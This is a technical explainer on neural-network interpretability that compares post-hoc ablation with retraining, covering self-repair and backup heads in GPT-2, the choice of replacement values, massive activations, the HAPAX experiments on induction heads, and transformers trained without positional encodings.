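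The mean gives the network a rough measure of how much of the sequence comes from each population. If the whole sequence comes from one population, that measure is nearly enough to label every position. At the middle level of difficulty, networks with only the first block gave the correct label at 91.6% of positions when their normalisation covered the whole sequence, and at 57.7% when it covered each position separately.

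Skipping the eight blocks also skips their normalisation layers. The first block still has one, but the block's weights learned alongside the other blocks and make poor use of the sequence-wide summary without them. A network trained with a single block learns to get the summary from that block's normalisation layer.

Tian tested this explanation by changing only which activations the normalisation used. The figures below are drops in accuracy, in percentage points, at the middle level of difficulty.

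| Source of μ and σ | Cost of skipping the blocks | Cost of training without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Training batches, then fixed values at test time | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| Whole sequence, each feature separately | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Whole sequence, groups of features | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

The gap nearly vanishes when no statistic covers the whole sequence at test time. But skipping the blocks reduces performance by about the same amount in every row, and all five kinds of trained network relied heavily on them. The rows differ in whether a smaller network can get the same information another way. Tian calls the post-hoc figure an overstatement, and it does overstate the architecture's need for a wide window. It may accurately measure how much the trained network relied on the blocks, but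 it doesn't separate the effect of their convolutions from that of their normalisation layers.

The two tests can also disagree about trends. In a milder version, Tian removed only the blocks with the widest windows and measured how much of the network's above-chance accuracy remained. After cutting the trained network, Tian found that this share fell from 79% on the easiest task to 28% on the hardest. After retraining, it fell only from 97% to 90%. Someone who ran only the first test would conclude that harder tasks depend much more on distant context.

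The exact ratios are uncertain because Tian used three seeds per condition. On the real genomes, the drop after retraining was 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of about one point. A drop one standard deviation larger or smaller would change the ratio from 16 to about 10 or 38. The effect also depends on long segments. When the simulated sequences switched population about ten times each, adding the eight blocks gained 17 points with sequence-wide normalisation and 22 points without it, so the summary could no longer replace much of the window.

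Transformers usually normalise each token separately, which removes this route. Tian checked the code of 13 published models that label sequences and found the route in two. Where it might exist, Tian recommends repeating the experiment with each position normalised separately, which takes one more training run.

### How the rest of a network hides a missing part

The best-known example of the opposite error comes from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. A typical test sentence describes Mary and John going to a shop and stops just before naming the person John gave a drink to. The model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure how strongly it prefers the right name by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

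*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified a group of attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They called the eight most influential replacements "backup name movers". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) points out that backups like these can look unimportant until the primary heads are disabled.

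McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of self-repair with two quantities from the study of causation:

Direct effect = output with component c replaced and all other components held at their normal values − normal output

Total effect = output with component c replaced and later components free to respond − normal output

An ordinary post-hoc ablation measures the total effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Replacing its output with something irrelevant has a direct effect of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the total effect is −0.2 and later parts of the model have restored 0.3.

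The direct effect is easy to compute in a transformer because the final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs. Researchers can calculate how much one component's output adds to a given token's logit, as long as they hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed.

McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model, even though removing a component also takes away something that later components use. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

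In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The late MLP layers, which often lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. When the researchers replaced middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

### Does dropout cause self-repair?

*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that the backup heads come from dropout, a technique that switches off random activations at each training step. A network trained this way has to work with parts missing, so backups would help it during training. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, and they wrote that their result disproves the suggestion.

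Their result shows that self-repair can develop without dropout, but not where GPT-2 Small's backup heads came from or how much dropout adds to self-repair in models that use it. The comparison is not a controlled training ablation because the two models also differ in size, training data and architecture. The experiments also differ. One removed selected heads on a task about names, and the other replaced whole layers on factual prompts. A controlled test would train several copies of one model with dropout and several without, then measure self-repair in both groups.

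McGrath and colleagues offer another explanation as a conjecture. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, networks with backups would suffer less from the damage. Testing this would also require intervening during training.

### Imperfect and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text by replacing the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text. They tested several families of language models, and for one model, Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the original effect on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

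Some of the repair came from normalization rather than from a backup component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains, including other components' support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's contribution and cancel less once the head is gone.

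Despite imperfect repair, researchers can often still use ablation to find which components matter for a task, because a few matter far more than the rest. Imperfect repair is a bigger problem when they want to measure how much a component contributes. Rushing and Nanda also informally observe that induction heads don't seem to have backups.

### Is repair a response to damage?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (October 2026), argues that the components behind "self-repair" were already counteracting the signal in the undamaged model, although the term suggests that they act only after damage. Removing the signal leaves them with less to counteract, and the result looks like repair.

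Some attention heads in GPT-2 Small lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted. Removing the name movers leaves these heads with less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two such heads.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Every statement had a partner with the opposite answer and otherwise identical wording, so the researchers could gradually shift the core neurons from their values on one statement to their values on the other. They call the position on this scale the dose, λ. A dose of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint, which carries no information about the answer.

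They then measured how much a later component *r* contributed to the correct verdict at each dose, and found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The first term is the component's contribution when the core neurons carry no signal. The slope γ_r measures how much that contribution changes with their signal. The researchers call a component with a negative slope a counterweight.

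Suppose own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −1.5. In the normal model, the component contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so it works against the correct answer. At a dose of 0, it contributes 0.5, so it supports the correct answer. If we compared only these two runs, the component would seem to have started compensating, although the rule governing it had not changed.

If a backup switched on only after enough damage, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. To test this, the researchers fitted lines to the contributions at three doses and used them to predict the contributions at two doses in between. The typical error was about 9% of a component's range. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

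These proportions may not hold for language models in general, because the researchers tested one task and selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The straight line also holds only within the normal range of doses. However, they found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small's name task, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line and all seven were counterweights.

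Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated weaker suppression from other kinds of repair. When they removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and the final normalisation for the rest.

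The 0.51 is compatible with the straight-line rule but fits less well with the idea of standing opposition. For example, a component with an own_r of 2 and a slope of −1 contributes 1 in the normal model and 2 after the signal disappears, so it supports the correct answer in both cases despite its negative slope. Many backup heads could be like this.

Repair also varied with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored slightly more than it had lost, while the largest, with 12 billion, restored about a quarter. On this task, a post-hoc ablation would therefore understate the importance of a same-sized contribution much more in the smallest model than in the largest. The study used one trained model of each size, so some of the difference could come from chance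 in training.

The large model still had working backups. When the researchers held selected backup heads at their normal outputs, which kept those heads from responding to the damage, the harm to the model's logit difference rose from 0.58 to 0.88.

An ablation can understate a part's importance even when the other parts don't change in response. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a simplified network in which several components add to one score and the sign of the score decides the answer. Suppose two components each contribute −1 on some input, for a total of −2. Removing either leaves −1, so the answer stays the same and each component looks dispensable. Replacing either with its value from a different input, say +3, gives +2 and reverses the answer, so each component looks decisive. The two tests disagree because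 one only subtracts a component's contribution, while the other also adds a new one.

### Choosing a replacement value

Most post-hoc ablations have to replace the missing output with something. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways this can harm a model. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value gives later components false information. This value may make the model treat the input as if it were a different one. It may also conflict with what the remaining components carry, creating a combination that never occurred in training and on which the model may not behave sensibly.

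The three usual replacement values all carry this risk. Zero may be far from anything the component normally produces. An average is closer to normal, but the component may never produce it on any real input. A value resampled from another input is realistic on its own, but may contradict the rest of the current input's activations. The dose, meaning the amount of signal removed, also differs between methods and varies from input to input in ways the researcher doesn't choose.

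Li and Janson reduce spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least harm. A constant can't carry information about a particular input, so this deletes as much information as the other methods do. For the median component in GPT-2 Small's name task, the best constant did 11% as much harm as zeros, 18% as much as resampled values and 33% as much as averages. So most of the harm measured by the usual methods came from the replacement value rather than the lost information.

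Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, give an extreme example. On a short text, one layer of the language model LLaMA2-7B produces about 40,000 activations. At most four of them are enormous, with the largest around 10,000 times the typical size. The researchers changed these few numbers at the layer where they first appear and measured average accuracy on five tests:

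| Replacement value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (normal model) | 68.95% |
| Zero | 36.75% |
| Average over many texts | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The model depends on the massive activations being large, but they carry almost no information about the text. They draw attention to a few tokens, such as the first one, and this adds a nearly constant vector to the output of the attention layers. Someone who had only set the massive activations to zero might have concluded that they carry vital information.

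Sun and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model with extra learned vectors in each attention head that could supply the constant directly. It performed as well as a standard GPT-2 but developed no massive activations. A finished model can therefore collapse when its massive activations are removed, even if a small change to the architecture before training would have made them unnecessary. The two results come from different models, though, because the researchers didn't have the computing power to retrain a large one. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites larger-scale evidence from Park and colleagues, who used a different optimiser to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model that lacks the usual activation outliers.

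Retraining avoids the problem of the replacement value because every weight adapts to the part's absence. For the same reason, some researchers test input features by removing them and retraining, instead of blanking them out in the inputs to an already trained model.

### How far does the comparison with genetics hold?

A network trained without a part resembles an animal with a germline knockout, since both develop without it from the start. A post-hoc ablation resembles a knockdown, which suddenly disables a part the system is set up to use. The results can also be similar. Tian's retrained networks did almost as well as the full ones, and most *egfl7* mutants had normal blood vessels, while sudden loss caused severe damage in both the networks and the animals.

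The match in timing is only approximate. Morpholinos act in very young embryos, so they can reveal what a gene does during development. A post-hoc ablation of a network happens after learning is over, so it is closer to a conditional knockout in an adult animal.

Both kinds of sudden removal can have side effects. An unsuitable replacement value can disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the part's function, much like a morpholino's off-target effects. A large block may also contain a second function, as Tian's blocks did. Researchers can check for these problems more easily in networks because trying another replacement value takes only another run.

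The comparison with genetics is weakest on the speed of compensation. Knockdowns are useful partly because they do not trigger the response that protected the *egfl7* mutants. Animals have faster forms of feedback too, but geneticists can often find a way to remove a gene's function that avoids the compensation they are worried about. In a language model, later components can offset a loss within the same forward pass, so ablating a part after training does not show what it does without compensation. Holding the later components fixed and measuring the part's direct effect gets closer, but it leaves out everything the part does through those components.

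Compensation also has a different cause in retrained networks than in zebrafish. In zebrafish, one trigger is the destruction of faulty mRNA, which geneticists can avoid by deleting the whole gene. Retraining has no equivalent trigger to remove. Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss, so if another way to make the same predictions is easy to learn, the network will probably learn it, however the researchers blocked the first.

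This pressure applies only to abilities that affect the loss, and it can't supply information that the network has no way to get. Tian's small networks recovered almost all their accuracy when normalisation gave them a summary of the sequence, and very little when it didn't.

Researchers can also copy a network exactly, which they can't do with an animal. They can run the same weights on the same input with and without a part, so the whole difference in output comes from the intervention. An injected embryo and its untreated sibling are different individuals, and geneticists can't hold every other gene at its normal activity while they remove one. Exact copies don't help in the same way with retraining, where researchers need several networks per condition, just as geneticists need many embryos.

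It is also harder to identify what compensated in a retrained network. A mutant fish has nearly the same genes as a normal one, so Rossi and colleagues could measure the same proteins in both and see that Emilin3a had increased. Two separately trained networks have no shared list of parts. The fifth head in one network's third layer may do something different from the fifth head in the other's. The cross-test that geneticists used on *egfl7* also has no simple equivalent, because the retrained network may contain nothing that corresponds to the part researchers removed from the first.

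## If the ability survives retraining, was the mechanism unnecessary?

An ability can survive retraining because the new model learned another way to do the same job, or because the retraining didn't completely remove the mechanism. Both possibilities matter for induction heads, which researchers have made easier to form, made harder to form, and removed from trained models.

### How an induction circuit works

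Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B and has to predict the next one. The pattern suggests C. A transformer can find it in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at C now carries the information that B came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second B searches for an earlier position that B came just before. It finds C.
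3. The induction head copies C to the output, which raises the logit of C.

An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this, because the induction head has to read what the previous-token head has already written. The circuit works for any tokens, including random ones, so researchers detect induction heads by showing the model *s* random tokens and then repeating them. If A(p, q) is the attention that a head at position *p* pays to position *q*, then:

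Prefix-matching score = mean of A(s + i, i + 1) over i = 1, …, s − 1

A head scores 1 if it always puts all its attention on the token that followed the current token's first appearance. The score measures only the search in step 2, so a head can score highly and still fail to copy the token it finds.

### The 2022 hypothesis

In-context learning means improving at a task from examples or text in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most of it in large transformers. They included heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones:

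Token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) over a short stretch of training, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in. Induction heads and a small bump in the loss curve appeared in the same stretch. One-layer models showed none of these changes. Olsson and colleagues saw the pattern in dozens of models, but they warned that the heads and the ability could have a common cause. For example, the models might have learned at that point to combine components in different layers, which would help with many things besides induction.

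They therefore changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to form. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each earlier position, the key. In the modified "smeared key" models, each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key at j = σ(α) × key at j + (1 − σ(α)) × key at j − 1

Training sets a separate α for each head, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. The key at C can now include information about B, so a single head can find C without an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual.

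This is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because a one-layer model can't be combining heads from different layers. But blended keys also give every head information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could help in other ways. And making a circuit easier to form can show that the ability follows, but not whether the ability could have developed without the circuit. Olsson and colleagues were similarly cautious, calling induction heads the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning and warning against strong inferences about large models.

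They also removed induction heads from small finished models. In models with attention heads but no MLP layers, these heads seemed to account for almost all of the token-loss difference. They had no such results for their full-scale models. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing a head from a finished model doesn't show that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

### Training without a reward for copying

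Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first tried to stop the circuit from forming by acting on the heads themselves. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads during training, the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position and went on copying. In a smaller model, they reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, and training produced about three times as many induction heads as usual. Copying still lowered the loss, so gradient descent kept producing mechanisms for it.

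They then changed what the loss rewards. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. It leaves a position out of the loss if a model could have predicted its token by induction. For tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the set of masked positions is:

M = { j : (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some i < j }

The loss is the average over the remaining positions, U:

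Loss = −(1/|U|) × sum over t in U of log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

In the sequence A B C A B C, the rule masks the second B and the second C, because the pairs A B and B C have already occurred. The second A isn't masked, because the pair C A is new. The model still takes the masked tokens as input, but its predictions of them don't affect its weights.

The rule removes the reward for copying and also trains the model against it. If the current token has appeared before, the next position counts toward the loss only when the text continues differently from every earlier time. Copying an earlier continuation is always wrong at those positions.

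Şahin and colleagues trained a baseline model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX masked 31.7% of the tokens. To test copying, they showed each model 25 random tokens, repeated all but the last, and asked for the missing one. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the baseline model's.

Masking nearly a third of the tokens might have harmed copying simply by giving the model less to learn from. The researchers checked this with a third model, for which they masked the same number of positions in each text but chose them at random. The results after 5,000 training steps were:

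| | Baseline | Random masking | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at copying random tokens | 93.7% | 93.5% | 13.3% |
| Loss on held-out text | 2.67 | 2.70 | 3.76 |

The drop in copying therefore depended on which positions the researchers masked. They stopped training the random-masking model at this point, so it can't serve as a control for the later results on other tasks.

### How the choice of test changes the verdict

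The researchers then tested 34 tasks that require the model to produce an answer rather than copy one. Each prompt contained five worked examples. In one task, the examples pair countries with their capitals, such as Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and the model must then give the capital of Egypt. The baseline model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%, so removing much of the copying had little effect on the average score.

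Copying can still help with some of these tasks. In one, the model must name the instrument a musician plays, and there are only four possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which no example shared the question's answer. The baseline model fell to 15.1%, while the HAPAX model rose to 22.1%.

| Type of task (number of tasks) | Baseline | HAPAX | Baseline, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
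|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Questions about whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Şahin and colleagues conclude that the baseline model earned part of its score on the standard test by copying answers from the examples. The drop to 15.1% supports this, but the second test has its own bias. It favours a model trained not to repeat what it has read, because every answer in its examples is wrong for the question. That would explain why the HAPAX model did better when the prompts were less helpful.

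The bias is strongest in tasks with few possible answers. If a task has only two labels, excluding the right one means all five examples show the wrong one. In judging whether a text is positive or negative, the baseline model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. Neither test cleanly measures how well the models had learned the task.

Word forms and translation allow the fairest comparison, because answers rarely repeat and excluding the repeated ones changes almost nothing. The HAPAX model did better on both, possibly because HAPAX counts only predictions that a model can't make by copying in the loss. For example, it gave the right past tense for 78.2% of verbs, against 55.3% for the baseline model. These results suggest that the HAPAX model lost little or none of its ability to learn such tasks from examples, but the seven-point lead on the second test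 probably exaggerates its advantage.

The HAPAX model usually did much worse than the baseline model on tasks that required picking the answer out of the prompt. For example, it scored 19.1% on repeating the first of three words, compared with 94.9% for the baseline. Whether in-context learning survived HAPAX training therefore depends on whether the term includes tasks like these.

### What the loss-based measure tracked

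The token-loss difference gives a third result. It jumped early in the baseline model's training, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but got worse as the HAPAX model trained. Anyone relying on this measure would have concluded that HAPAX prevented in-context learning, even though the HAPAX model was learning the non-copying tasks at about the same time as the baseline.

Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden jump disappeared from the baseline model's curve, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The original measure had mostly tracked copying. Nearly a third of the tokens in the training data complete a pair that has already occurred in the same text, and a token late in a text has more earlier pairs to match. A model that learns to copy should therefore improve more at the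 500th token than at the 50th.

These results support part of the 2022 hypothesis. The token-loss difference rises when copying heads form and doesn't rise when training discourages copying. Olsson and colleagues knew that other researchers used "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples, but chose the loss-based definition because it was more general. HAPAX weakens the case for extending their conclusion to tasks where the model can't copy the answer.

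### Does the baseline model use its induction heads?

The HAPAX model shows that a network can learn these tasks without the usual sudden formation of induction heads, but a normally trained network may still rely on those heads. Testing whether it does requires ablating them after training.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average. If this made the right answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

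In 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with worked examples more than removing random heads did. However, the same head often scores fairly high on both the induction and function-vector measures. In most of the models, the strongest function-vector heads, which carry task information, ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so an experiment aimed at induction heads can also remove function-vector heads.

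Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

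This suggests that large models depend little on pure induction heads for these tasks, but self-repair could make the heads look less important than they are. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that induction heads don't seem to have backups, which makes such masking less likely.

Other post-hoc experiments found larger effects. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) gave Llama-3-8B ten labelled letter sequences and asked it to label another. Sequences such as X H X H had the label "Foo" and random ones had the label "Bar". The model was right 91.3% of the time. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores cut this to 59.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing random heads from the same layers cut it only to 85.9%.

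Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier in the prompt. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, so most of the damage came from losing the induction pattern. This doesn't contradict Yin and Steinhardt's result, because both labels appear in the prompt and copying can help. Crosbie and Shutova didn't exclude function-vector heads from the ablation, so some of the heads they removed may also have carried task information.

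Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, changed training in the opposite direction to HAPAX by mixing short copying exercises into ordinary text. Each exercise had 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in their original or reverse order. They kept the total computation the same and trained models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers but didn't consistently improve learning from examples. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on a set of 19 simple tasks.

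That model also relied most on its induction heads. Removing the top 2% in each layer lowered its score by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for the same number of random heads. The same removal lowered the scores of the models trained with copying exercises by 8.7% to 14.5%. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises spread the computation over more heads, some of which act as backups. They didn't separate function-vector heads either, and the exercises replaced some ordinary text, which may have affected the models in other ways.

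When Şahin and colleagues removed the two strongest previous-token heads from their baseline model, its accuracy fell close to zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy fell gradually as they removed more of these heads. This is another sign that the baseline depended on parts of the induction circuit. But previous-token heads also have other functions, such as joining the pieces of words split into several tokens, so the result doesn't isolate induction.

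Normally trained models therefore use heads with high prefix-matching scores for at least some tasks with worked examples. How much these heads contribute through induction, rather than through their other functions, probably depends on the task and the size of the model.

### Are induction heads a stepping stone?

Learning a task from examples might require induction heads early in training even if the finished model relies on something else. Yin and Steinhardt found evidence consistent with this in checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the other direction.

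They offer two possible explanations. Induction may be a simple early version of the function-vector mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective one. Or function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall as they split attention between the two. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which doesn't fit well with the first explanation if it means they all grow out of induction heads. And removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of harm, which is surprising under the second explanation if induction is an essential part of what they do.

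Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the first explanation by removing induction heads during training, and HAPAX comes close to that test. The HAPAX model still developed function-vector heads, and removing those heads still damaged its performance on the non-copying tasks. Models therefore don't need a sudden wave of strong induction heads to develop function-vector heads, but they might still need a weaker form of induction, which HAPAX didn't eliminate.

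### How much did HAPAX remove?

In the baseline model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. In the HAPAX model, one did, and it developed gradually over about 1,800 steps. Many of the other heads no longer copied the matching token. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model made that token less likely, compared with two in the baseline model.

HAPAX is therefore closer to a mutation that leaves a gene partly working than to a complete knockout. The final HAPAX model still copied random tokens about a third as accurately as the baseline model. Its accuracy was 13.3% at step 5,000, so it improved after that unless the baseline had become much worse at copying by the end of training. One strong head and several weak ones might be enough to help other mechanisms develop.

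Şahin and colleagues investigated why prefix matching persisted when the loss no longer rewarded it. They took the output of the baseline model's fourth layer at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model before training, when all its weights were random. At step 5,000, the fourth layer contained a previous-token head, but no strong induction heads had formed in that layer or earlier ones. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest in the trained baseline model. Two of the HAPAX model's three strongest prefix-matching heads also responded.

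The random starting weights therefore seem to give some heads a slight tendency to match prefixes that appears once information about the previous token is available. Models have other reasons to learn previous-token heads, so masking the loss doesn't remove that information. At 0.122, the effect is far weaker than in a working induction head. This tendency can explain where the remaining matching started, but not how one head reached a score above 80%.

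The researchers also tried a stricter version that masked a position even if an earlier pair of tokens was only similar. For example, the token "National" counts as similar to the same word with a leading space. This version masked 52.5% of tokens and left copying accuracy 89% below the baseline model's. It also lowered the average on the 34 non-copying tasks to 10.9%, or 12.8% when the answer was excluded from the examples.

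Removing copying more thoroughly thus came with a larger loss of the other ability. The remaining induction heads may have been helping, or the extra masking may have removed text the model needed for other reasons. Şahin and colleagues favour the second explanation, but they didn't train a model with the same amount of random masking to check. The results on individual tasks are mixed. The stricter model did about as well as the baseline model at naming capitals (29.1% against 29.6%) and better at translation, but worse at forming past tenses (38.9% against 55.3%). Holding part of the circuit fixed during training would test this more directly.

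The main comparison uses one training run per method, and its margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between runs. Two more pairs of runs, with different seeds, hardware and numerical precision, showed the same general pattern. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters also showed it, with the HAPAX model averaging 25.2% on the non-copying tasks and the baseline model 23.0%.

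All these models are small by current standards, and even the baselines scored below 10% on many of the tasks. The 1-billion-parameter runs also ended at step 19,900, soon after the point where Yin and Steinhardt saw function-vector heads begin to appear in Pythia models. A model trained for longer might benefit more from its early induction heads than these models did, or it might come to depend on them even less.

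## Does an equally good retrained model compute in the same way?

A retrained model can match the baseline model's score and still work differently inside. The HAPAX model had far fewer strong induction heads than its baseline but did about as well on non-copying tasks. Researchers have looked more closely at language models trained without positional encodings and at small networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock.

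### Language models without positional encodings

An attention head's weighted average doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. If nothing marked the position of each token, a head in the first layer would produce the same output at "man" in "dog bites man" and "bites dog man".

Most transformers therefore use positional encodings, which supply this information explicitly. Learned encodings are vectors, one for each position, that the model adds to the token vectors before the first layer. Sinusoidal encodings work the same way but use fixed vectors made from sine and cosine waves. ALiBi lowers each of a head's attention scores in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encodings (RoPE), the usual choice in current language models, rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with position, so a score depends on the distance between the two tokens.

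In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with three of these methods and with none, then compared their perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 13 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

| Positional encoding | Perplexity on varied text (1.3 billion parameters) | Perplexity on Wikipedia (247 million parameters) |
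|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 20.97 |
| Learned | 13.05 | 20.42 |
| Sinusoidal | 12.93 | 20.16 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 19.71 |

The models without encodings were always slightly worse, but they came close to the models with learned encodings. The gap of 0.55 on Wikipedia could be chance, since earlier work with a similar model found differences of up to 0.9 between seeds. ALiBi's advantage on varied text shrank from 2.2 points at 125 million parameters to 0.6 at 1.3 billion.

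These scores could mean that word order matters little for predicting text, or that the models found another way to track it. To find out which, Haviv and colleagues trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict a token's position from its vector after a given layer. In the model without encodings, the probe did no better than chance at the first layer. Its accuracy rose sharply within four layers, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as in the model with learned encodings.

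A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore shuffled all the text before a chosen token and measured how well the model predicted that token. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model depends on word order. It may not depend on the exact signal the probe detected, because a model that tracked only which tokens were neighbours would also do badly on shuffled text.

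### How a model can work out positions

The position information probably comes from the causal mask, the rule that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the mask lets a model count the tokens it can attend to. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly and the first token of the text has a distinctive vector. At position 4, that token gets a quarter of the attention, and at position 100 it gets a hundredth. Later layers can compute the position from this share. The shares at positions 100 and 101 are almost equal, which fits the finding that the probe became less precise further into the text.

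Haviv and colleagues tested the conjecture on a masked language model, which has no causal mask. It predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, so every position can attend to the same tokens. Its perplexity was 4.06 with learned position encodings and 147.18 without any. This supports the conjecture, although masked and causal models also differ in what they learn to predict.

Later work examined how the signal could arise. Gelberg and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that the first attention layer of a causal model can reconstruct positions exactly and that later layers can imitate positional encodings. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not show that training produces them. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes the signal to similarity between nearby embeddings, the vectors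 that represent tokens.

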